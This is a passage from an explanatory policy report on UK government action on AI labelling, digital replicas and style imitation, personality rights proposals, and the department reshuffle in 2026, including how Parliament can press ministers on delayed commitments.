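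Ofcom has a statutory duty to publish a media literacy strategy. The government published its own action plan on 16 March 2026, the day the House of Lords debated the Committee's earlier report on media literacy. In that debate, a speaker for the Committee described the sector as "fragmented, underfunded and underevaluated" (Parallel Parliament, *Media Literacy (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2026). According to Wiggin, ministers had already ruled out a levy on technology companies to fund more media literacy work.

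In the Response, the government said it was working with Ofcom to improve understanding of AI-generated content. The Society for Computers and Law reported that Ofcom was also studying what new knowledge and skills people might need. This is useful preparation, but the society's summary mentions no way to make platforms act.

The government could also have addressed labelling in its response to the consultation on children's online safety, published in August, but Illingworth found no mention of it. The response did promise lessons on deepfakes and listed spotting AI-generated content among its media literacy priorities. Schools will start teaching the new curriculum in September 2028.

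### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The government said in March that it would monitor other countries' labelling rules, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the closest model. It came into force on 2 August 2026, according to Edwards, and a similar law took effect in California the same day.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets separate rules for marking AI-generated content and for labelling it. Companies that provide AI systems must mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. People and organisations that use AI professionally must tell audiences when content is a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. For evidently artistic or fictional work, the deepfake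 notice must not interfere with the audience's enjoyment.

These rules handle partly generated work better than the Committee's proposal in one respect. They cover content that AI has "manipulated", so the altered recording of the politician would need a notice. Providers don't have to mark output when the AI only helps with standard editing, but Edwards pointed out that they still may. She thought the rule would be nearly useless if it banned marks on everything except wholly AI-generated text. A broad mark is easier to apply, because Anthropic can hardly know how much of a finished novel came from Claude, but its breadth also makes its meaning vague.

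The EU's rules would help Ganley's disappointed reader less. A copycat novel isn't text about a matter of public interest, so Article 50 doesn't require a visible label on it. Its text might contain a watermark, but the article doesn't require the online shop to look for one. The Committee's proposed duty on platforms could fill that gap.

Guillaume Meyer, a developer, disliked how Anthropic had applied Claude's watermark, so he almost immediately released a tool that he said removed it. Edwards doubted that labelling duties were very useful, because ordinary users would accept automatic marks while unscrupulous ones would remove them or switch to services without them.

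Her criticism is strongest against labels as a defence against deliberate fraud. Many AI-generated pictures come from people who have no reason to hide how they made them, and audiences can still recognise those pictures from automatic marks if platforms display the information. Reed Smith's *AI transparency in the UK and EU* describes the European Commission's draft code of practice to help companies comply with Article 50. RPC saw British policy moving in a similar direction, but the government has so far promised only proposals on best practice.

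## Imitations of a person's face, voice or style

Listeners can learn from a label that AI produced the voice on a recording, but the label doesn't give the imitated singer any power to stop the recording. Although the Committee mostly defended existing copyright law, it thought the law fell short on imitation, and it asked the government for protections against unauthorised digital replicas and outputs "in the style of" a creator.

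### Why copyright does not cover a voice

Suppose a folk singer from Cardiff has released two albums. A stranger uses them to train a voice-cloning model that can reproduce her timbre, vowels and the way she slides between notes. He writes and sings a new song, uses the model to make his singing sound like hers, and uploads the track to a streaming service.

The stranger wrote the words and the tune, so the track doesn't copy any of her songs. It doesn't copy her recordings either. Copyright in a sound recording lets its owner stop people copying those particular sounds, but anyone may make new sounds that resemble them. Copyright doesn't protect her voice itself, because it isn't a work that somebody created.

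A photograph of a person's face is a copyright work, but Dr Hayleigh Bosher of Brunel told the Committee that the rights often belong to the photographer, the producer or whoever commissioned the picture. The victim of a deepfake therefore usually can't bring a copyright claim, and even one who owns the rights may struggle to prove infringement.

The stranger may have infringed copyright by copying the albums to train his program. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) quotes John Enser, a media lawyer at CMS, as saying that anyone who uses an actor's voice to make a deepfake has "probably infringed someone's IP rights". But Enser added that those rights may belong to a film studio. If a record company owns the Cardiff singer's albums, it can decide not to sue, or license them for cloning if her contract allows that.

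### Other laws that might stop the cloned song

Performers' rights come closest to preventing such imitations. Under the 1988 Act, performers can refuse to let anyone record their live performances or copy those recordings. Dr Andres Guadamuz of the University of Sussex told the Committee that performers have no right over adaptations, so a singer who has agreed to a recording may struggle to stop someone cloning her voice from it. CMS's *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026) adds that these rights may not cover a wholly new AI-generated performance. The Cardiff singer never performed the stranger's song, so there is no recording of her singing it for these rights to protect.

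A claim in passing off requires goodwill, a misrepresentation and damage. In 2002 the racing driver Eddie Irvine won such a case over a radio station's advertisement. It used a photograph of him, altered to show him holding a radio instead of a mobile phone, so that he appeared to endorse the station. A famous singer could bring a similar claim if someone sold a track in her cloned voice as her new single. The Cardiff singer would first have to show that enough people know her. She would probably also lose if the stranger had honestly labelled the track an AI imitation, because then he would not have misled anyone.

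Data protection law covers people whether or not they are famous. Recordings of an identifiable living person are personal data, and a convincing imitation of that person's voice probably is too. Anyone using them would need a lawful basis, and the person could object, ask for the data to be deleted, complain to the regulator or sue for compensation. But the law has exemptions for art and journalism, and a company may argue that its legitimate interests outweigh the person's. The protection ends when the person dies.

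Ashfords' *AI, copyright and digital replicas* describes passing off, trade marks and data protection as "piecemeal protection" that often helps only celebrities or people with commercial goodwill. This criticism is fair for passing off and largely fair for trade marks, because a voice is hard to register. It is less fair for data protection, which may well be an unknown singer's best claim against a company she can identify.

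Defamation would help only if the song caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation. Racist lyrics might do that if listeners believed she had sung them, but a pleasant love song would not, even if it took listeners away from her own music. She could also object under the 1988 Act if the stranger falsely credited her as the songwriter, but that right doesn't cover falsely crediting her as the singer.

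The criminal law is much stronger on sexual images. It is an offence to create or share a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, whether or not the victim is well known. People imitated in other deepfakes, including the cloned song, mostly have to rely on the civil claims above. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights described the law on AI harms generally as "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*.

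The Cardiff singer may therefore have a claim if the stranger copied her albums, misused her data or misled her audience, but not simply because he used her voice.

### Why style is harder to protect

The Committee treated style as part of the same gap. It heard that AI imitations of an artist's style were among the "most acute harms" from generative AI, because they can take commissions from the artist without copying a substantial part of any work. For example, a publisher that once hired an illustrator for her loose watercolours might now generate similar images instead.

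The harm to the illustrator may be as great as the harm to the singer, but it would be much harder to define in law. A court can ask whether people who know the singer would think the voice was hers. But many artists share a style, and nearly all of them learned it partly from others. In about 1911, Pablo Picasso and Georges Braque painted pictures so similar that experts can struggle to tell them apart. If one of them had owned the style, he could have stopped the other from painting in it.

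Guadamuz told the Committee that protecting style through copyright would come "dangerously close to granting monopolies over artistic techniques and conventions". The Committee quoted this warning and still asked for protection against "in the style of" uses. It presumably meant protection outside copyright, but it did not explain how a court would distinguish an unlawful imitation from ordinary influence.

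In 2015 a US jury found that the song "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's copyright in "Got to Give It Up". More than 200 musicians supported an unsuccessful appeal, arguing that the verdict punished songwriters for taking inspiration from earlier music. A right over style would invite many more such cases, and large record companies could afford to bring them against new bands more easily than an illustrator could afford to sue an AI company.

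Parliament could make the right apply only to AI-generated work. A reasonable argument for this is that a human imitator needs years of practice and can produce only so many pictures, while an image generator can produce thousands in a day. But the number of imitations doesn't help a court decide whether any one of them is too close. Human artists also use these tools, so an illustrator who finished a landscape with AI might have to worry about claims from anyone who had painted a similar one.

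A narrower rule could stop companies from using a living artist's name to sell imitations, for example by advertising a button that makes pictures "in the style of" her. It would be much easier to enforce, though users could still describe her style without naming her.

The illustrator might gain more from control over whether developers train on her pictures. A model usually needs examples of them to imitate her closely, so a developer that needed her permission would have to pay her or do without them. This would not require giving anyone ownership of a style. The Committee's recommendations on licensing may therefore do more to limit style imitation than its recommendation on style, although they would be hard to apply to models trained abroad.

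### The government's answer

Ministers broadly agreed with the Committee about digital replicas. According to Slaughter and May, they shared its concern that existing law may not deal adequately with deepfakes. The Society for Computers and Law went further, reporting that the government agreed the law was outdated. Ministers repeated their March promise of a summer consultation and said they would study the rights that other countries are creating.

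Ministers appear not to have answered the Committee's request on style. Wiggin listed replicas and style together as one of the Committee's main recommendations, but described the promised consultation as covering harms where someone's "likeness is replicated without their permission". That would not cover imitations of an illustrator's watercolours. None of the other work ministers promised concerns style either. There are good reasons to refuse a right over style, and ministers would have helped illustrators more by stating them.

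The government's December 2024 consultation asked whether to create personality rights or amend performers' rights instead, as Harbottle & Lewis' *AI, deepfakes and the protection of personality rights* explains. One of the government's working groups also discussed the subject before ministers promised a new consultation, more than a year after the first.

The new consultation had not opened by 30 November 2026. On 1 September, a few days after a group of actors called for a law against voice cloning, *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was still promising one. In October, a Commons committee asked for a date. At the end of November, the culture department said the consultation would begin before the end of the year, according to Inquisitr.

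The delay is harder to justify here than on AI training, where the AI and creative industries want opposite things. Google told the Committee that unauthorised replicas were among the "most pressing concerns" about intellectual property and generative AI. Ministers have to decide how to protect what their March statement, published by UK Parliament, called legitimate innovation, and a consultation is a suitable place to ask about that. For example, a film studio might use a replica to make a consenting actor look younger.

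### Equity's letter

Performers grew impatient with the wait. On 30 September, after the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, promised action on abusive images, the performers' union Equity (2026) asked her to introduce personality rights. In November it organised an open letter with the same demand, signed by Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Judi Dench, Olivia Colman and Stephen Fry, among others. CMS noted that Fry's voice had allegedly been cloned for a narration. The letter had 5,000 signatures by 25 November. Five days later, Bryant (2026) reported more than 6,000 in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*.

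Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers* contains the full text. The signatories want everyone, "whether performer, politician or member of the public", to have rights over their voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness. They describe sexualised videos of women, deepfakes of politicians meant to damage democracy, and replicas that have undermined performers' livelihoods.

They also wrote that there are "no protections in place", which is an exaggeration. Criminal offences already cover the sexualised videos, and a new civil right would mainly give those victims another way to take legal action. Enser's phrase, "no direct protections", is more accurate for performers.

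Equity has also tried to protect its members through contracts. In late November, members were voting on an agreement with Pact, the producers' trade body, that included protections on digital replicas. The union had failed to win a guarantee that producers would delete replicas, according to Inquisitr. Such an agreement can help an actor whose producer scans her face, but it doesn't bind a stranger who clones her voice.

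### Who should hold the right, and whether they can sell it

Equity proposes two levels of protection. Only professional performers would have a property right, which they could license for agreed uses and periods. Everyone else could object to unauthorised replicas and false attribution.

Denmark's government proposed something similar in a bill it sent to the European Commission in October 2025. One part would protect everyone from having realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice published without their consent. The other would protect performing artists against realistic digital imitations of their performances. The first part would cover the Cardiff singer, even though she had never sung the stranger's song.

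In the United States, the NO FAKES Act would give every individual a property right in their voice and visual likeness, which they could license to others. Members of Congress introduced the fourth version in May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. It had not become law by mid-November, when the head of the talent agency CAA was still urging Congress to pass it. Many US states already have publicity rights, but Bosher told the Lords committee that these typically focus on celebrities and advertising, so other victims have less protection.

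Dr Alina Trapova of University College London opposed treating protection against deepfakes as "a licensing opportunity or another stream of revenue", and wanted separate legislation rather than an extension of copyright. Her approach suits a teacher whose pupils have made a humiliating deepfake of her, because she wants it removed, not a fee. It suits a voice actor less well, because she may be happy for a company to use a clone of her voice and needs a right that she can license.

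BECS, the performers' collecting society, told the Committee that people should be able to license their replica rights but not assign them, because anyone who sells them outright may lose control of their own voice. A 19-year-old singer, for example, might sign hers away in her first record contract, and years later the company could release new songs in her voice without asking her.

That may not be enough, because an exclusive licence that never expires has almost the same effect as a sale. A time limit and a requirement to describe each use would help. A 2024 California law can make a contract's replica clause unenforceable if the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and the performer had no lawyer or union to represent her.

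Data protection and defamation law don't protect the dead in the UK, so a dead singer's family could do little about a new album that imitates her voice. The NO FAKES Act would give estates a claim. In Britain, the MP Chi Onwurah proposed a bill in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* that would require explicit consent for digital copies of people, but with possible exemptions for the dead and for educational research.

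If a person's right over their face and voice continued after death, their estate could use it to stop a company from exploiting a dead singer. But an estate could also license a politician's voice only to documentary makers who promised a flattering portrait. A short period of protection after death, with an exception for history and biography, would reduce that risk.

### The case against a broad right

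The strongest objections to a personality right concern freedom of expression. Academics cited by the Committee warned that a broad right could inhibit biographies and historical works or restrict news reporting. Free speech groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, have urged US senators not to advance the NO FAKES Act in its current form.

Senator Ted Cruz defended the AI-generated videos that Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, used in his campaign for mayor of Los Angeles. Some showed Pratt as Batman or Luke Skywalker. Those scenes are a weak argument against the bill, because a candidate hardly needs permission to show his own face. A video that made his opponent look ridiculous would be a proper test of the bill.

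The Danish bill exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society. The exemption does not cover misinformation likely to seriously harm other people's rights or essential interests. The bill would probably allow an obviously absurd video of a prime minister singing, but not a realistic one of him announcing that polling stations had closed. The exemption for pastiche, which means imitating another person's style, is hard to reconcile with the Committee's request on style.

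Equity's proposal is broader because it includes mannerisms and movement. I think it would be too broad if the law protected them separately from a performer's face or voice. They help make a replica convincing when combined with the face or voice, but on their own they are close to style. Comedians have imitated Charlie Chaplin's walk for a century, and an animator should not need permission to give a cartoon penguin a similar one.

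Onwurah's draft definition covers digital representations that simulate a person's appearance or "cognitive performance", including characteristics such as their values or preferences. She wants it to cover the profiles that technology companies use to predict behaviour and target advertising. Those profiles may deserve regulation, but a law that covered both them and cloned voices would be much harder to write clearly.

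A right limited to realistic, digitally generated imitations of identifiable people would avoid many of these difficulties. It would not restrict human impersonators, and would protect the Cardiff singer without giving anyone control over folk singing. Courts would still have to deal with accidental resemblances, since an invented voice may sound like a real person's.

### What platforms would have to do

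The Cardiff singer may never discover who uploaded the song, so she needs the streaming service to remove it. Under the NO FAKES Act, she could send the service a notice. If the service took the song down, the uploader could send a counter-notice, and the service would have to restore the song within 14 days unless she went to court.

This gives the uploader a fair chance to answer a false complaint, but if a singer can't afford to sue, the song goes back up. The bill would make anyone who knowingly made a material misrepresentation in a counter-notice liable for at least $25,000, but she might have to go to court to enforce that too.

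The penalties for platforms create the opposite problem. A service could owe $5,000 for each copy or showing of an unauthorised replica, up to $750,000 per replica, but would lose very little by removing a lawful parody. A satirical video taken down ten days before an election might not return until after the vote.

A British law could deal with both problems with a quick, inexpensive way to settle disputed takedowns. Some cases would be easy, such as a cloned song that nobody claims is satire, but others would need a decision within days, especially during an election campaign. The government could use its planned consultation to ask who should make those decisions and who should pay for them.

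## Who has to carry out the commitments

Ministers in two departments promised the consultation on digital replicas and the three other pieces of work. In July 2026, about two months after the Response, a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished one of the departments. By early December the government had apparently still not said which minister leads on AI and copyright.

### The science and culture departments in May 2026

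The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promoted AI and was also responsible for copyright law, through the Intellectual Property Office. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) represented the creative industries in government. Parliament's record of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report lists only DSIT as the department required to respond.

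In practice the two secretaries of state handled the subject jointly. Liz Kendall of DSIT and Lisa Nandy of DCMS gave evidence together in January, each with a director-general from her department, according to UK Parliament's transcript. Baroness Keeley wrote to both on 27 March. The Committee's correspondence includes a joint letter from the two ministers dated 12 May, three days before the Response came out.

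The departments also shared a more junior minister. Ian Murray was a minister at DSIT as well when he answered a question to DCMS in March (Murray, 2026, *Copyright*), and his predecessor, Sir Chris Bryant, had worked for both. So one person could hear creators' complaints at DCMS and take them to DSIT, which is in charge of copyright law.

### How Burnham divided the science department's work

Burnham gave his first speech as prime minister on 20 July and began reorganising the government the same day. He removed Kendall and put Jonathan Reynolds in charge of an enlarged business department, according to Enterprise Nation's *PM brings AI to cabinet as tech department merged with business*. Mann (2026) reported in *CMS dept regains digital brief; Nandy stays put* that Nandy and Murray stayed at DCMS.

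The government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, explains where DSIT's main functions went:

- **The Cabinet Office**, which supports the prime minister, took over AI strategy, the use of AI in public services, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. A new AI Taskforce works alongside it.
- **DCMS** took on telecoms, online safety and disinformation, and added "Digital" to the front of its name.
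- **The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST)**, the renamed business department, took on science and innovation.

The fact sheet mentions neither copyright nor the Intellectual Property Office. Similarly, Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* noted that nobody yet knew which department would sponsor the data protection regulator.

The Minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet. He probably has a role in both the Cabinet Office and BIST. He wrote to a committee of MPs from the Cabinet Office on 23 September (Narayan, 2026), but the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had addressed its letter earlier that month, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), to him at both.

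BIST appears to be responsible for copyright, since it signed the government's August reply to Phelan's petition on training data. That would fit with the Intellectual Property Office having belonged to the business department before DSIT existed. But the reply doesn't settle which department is responsible for each commitment. DCMS spoke in November about the consultation on digital replicas. Responsibility for labelling is less clear, because DCMS now deals with disinformation, but Narayan told the Commons in June that the government would set up the labelling taskforce.

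The new arrangement isn't obviously worse for creators. DSIT had to both promote AI and look after copyright, and if BIST now has copyright, those two jobs are somewhat more separate. But a photographer who wants to know why the government's work is late may have to ask three departments, each of which could be waiting for another. The Institute for Government, a think tank, defended DSIT, saying it "made sense" because it had brought related policies together.

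The reorganisation probably slowed the work, but it can't explain all of the delay. The government had apparently not set up the labelling taskforce by 8 June, six weeks before Burnham took office.

### Baroness Keeley's appeal to the new prime minister

Four weeks after Burnham's first speech, Baroness Keeley (2026) published *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* in *Rolling Stone UK*, asking him to read the Committee's conclusions. She praised him for moving quickly to cut business rates, a property tax, for music venues, but argued that unlicensed AI training was making it harder for musicians to earn a living. She wrote that if the government thinks the creative industries are a pillar of future growth, as it had said, it should act on that belief.

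Cutting business rates was much easier for the government than ruling out a copyright exception would be. The tax cut costs the Treasury money, but no other industry has much reason to oppose it. Ruling out an exception would disappoint the large AI companies that asked for one.

Ten days later, the reply to Phelan showed that the promises still stood after the change of prime minister. BIST mentioned all four pieces of work but gave no dates, even for the consultation due that summer.

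In a reply to a petition, BIST also slightly changed the test for reform. Ministers had said in May that any change to copyright law must meet their objectives for the economy and UK citizens. BIST wrote that changes must be workable and "support the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy". Taken literally, this rules out an exception that helps AI companies at creators' expense, even if the country gains overall. The wording is probably weak evidence of a new policy, because a petition reply is an odd place to announce one and ministers could still argue that an exception would help both sectors.

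### Dame Caroline Dinenage's letter

Dame Caroline Dinenage chairs the Commons committee that scrutinises DCMS. In ALCS's interview *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP*, published on 23 September 2026, she complained that "we are no further forward than we were two years ago". This is fair as a description of the law, which hasn't changed, but a little harsh overall, since two years earlier ministers were about to propose an opt-out that they no longer prefer.

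On 13 October she wrote to Murray from the House of Commons. DCMS had said it would work with other departments on AI and copyright, but she told him "it remains unclear which minister and department have lead responsibility". She asked him six questions:

1. Who is now responsible for AI and copyright?
2. What is DCMS doing, through both ministers and officials, to get creators' interests into the government's AI strategy?
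3. When will the consultation on digital replicas open?
4. How far has the government got with the labelling taskforce, and will the interim report still appear in the autumn?
5. What is the government doing to support collective licensing, including for smaller and independent creators?
6. When will it publish the review of creators' control over their works?

Ministers had promised a working group on small creative organisations, but the fifth question covers support for licensing more broadly. Murray could therefore answer it by describing other support, without saying whether the group had ever met.

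Dinenage asked for answers by 30 October. Her committee had apparently not published a reply by early December, although it may have received one. DCMS partly answered the third question by saying at the end of November that the consultation would begin before the end of the year.

Other ministers had answered letters about AI more quickly that autumn. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September about AI safety and about the chair of a public research agency who was taking a job at Anthropic. She asked for a reply by 18 September. McDonald (2026), a minister at BIST, replied that day about the agency but left the AI safety questions for Narayan to answer separately. A prompt reply can therefore be incomplete when responsibility is divided, and Dinenage's questions probably involve more departments than Onwurah's did.

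### Ministers' statements on AI in October and November

The government's large AI announcements that autumn were mostly about security and investment. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, included £165 million for defences against biological threats, £120 million for the AI Security Institute and a further £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. Keeley had asked in May for copyright conditions on that fund. The government could have announced some with the new money, but the opening summary of the package doesn't mention copyright.

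On 30 November, Burnham appeared before the MPs who chair the Commons select committees, including Dinenage. According to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), he set out principles for keeping AI under human control. One was transparency, by which he meant that developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. This would not require developers to tell novelists whether their books had been copied.

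This may explain why Dinenage worried that the government might overlook the creative industries, even though it doesn't cancel any of the four promises. The people writing the AI strategy now work close to the prime minister, who has less time for copyright because he is also dealing with cyberattacks and the possibility of AI systems that nobody can control.

### What Parliament can do about a late promise

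A select committee can't enforce even the government's undertaking to answer its reports within two months. The Lords committee didn't wait long for its response compared with the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published its report on AI on 14 September and was due a response by 14 November. The government had still not issued one by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

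Letters like Dinenage's have no legal force, but a committee can publish them with a deadline, so anyone can see when a minister has missed it.

Members of either House can also put written questions to ministers, who are expected to answer within a couple of weeks but can choose how much to say. In March 2026 a member asked Nandy to publish the government's new policy on copyright. Murray replied 12 days later, on 16 March, that a report would be out by 18 March. In October 2025 a member asked DSIT how it was enforcing copyright against AI developers. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan began his answer by restating the law.

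A narrow question can get more information. Narayan's June answer, for example, showed that the labelling taskforce probably didn't exist yet. Asking who leads on copyright might also work. Departments pass on questions that belong to another department, so even if the answer was vague, the name on it would suggest which department leads.

The Committee arranged for Kendall and Nandy to return on 30 June with two of their officials. Questions are harder to avoid in person, because members can ask a follow-up. The Committee's notice listed three possible subjects: progress since March, which reforms were still under consideration, and whether delay was holding back the licensing market. A Lords committee can't order members of the Commons to attend, but ministers normally come when invited. The session's timing was a larger weakness, because Kendall lost her job three weeks later and Reynolds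 or Narayan would have to keep any promise she made that day.

The Committee could invite them too. Parliament's record lists no closing date for the Committee's inquiry into AI and copyright, but the members have moved on to other work. They held their fifth public session on online safety on 3 November (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026).

The House of Lords usually debates its committees' reports, and a minister has to reply at the end. A reply would be particularly useful now, because ministers in the Lords speak for the whole government and couldn't easily say that the question belonged to another department. But peers can't force the minister to announce anything, and these debates rarely end in a vote. The House had apparently not debated the Committee's report by early December, which isn't unusually slow. Baroness Featherstone (2024), in *Large Language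 Models and Generative AI*, spoke in a debate held more than nine months after the Committee report it covered, with a general election in between.

Only an amendment to a bill can turn a promise into a legal duty, and peers have already done this once on AI and copyright. The Lords had spent nearly 44 hours on the data bill by one of its last debates, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. They spent nine and a half of those hours on the last four rounds of "ping-pong", in which the two Houses send a bill back and forth until they agree on its text. By then, AI and copyright was the only subject still in dispute.

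Peers got deadlines instead of the disclosure duty they wanted. In the final debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Commons Amendments* (2025), the minister promised a "meaningful update within six months" of the bill's passing. Kendall published the update on 15 December 2025, a few days early, and said in UK Parliament's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Progress Update* (2025) that she was fulfilling a commitment under the Act. Ministers published the March report on the last day the Act allowed.

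The government has a much worse record on the dates it set for itself. It missed the summer date for the consultation on digital replicas and apparently the autumn date for the interim report on labelling. This record is a good argument for putting dates in law, even though the sample is small and writing a report is easier than running a consultation or getting AI companies and authors to agree on labels.

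Peers could, for example, amend a bill to require ministers to publish the review of creators' control within six months. The bill's subject would have to be close enough to the review's, and the Commons, where the government has a majority, would have to accept the amendment. Ministers might well agree to a deadline for a review, as they did in 2025, because it would not commit them to a particular policy.
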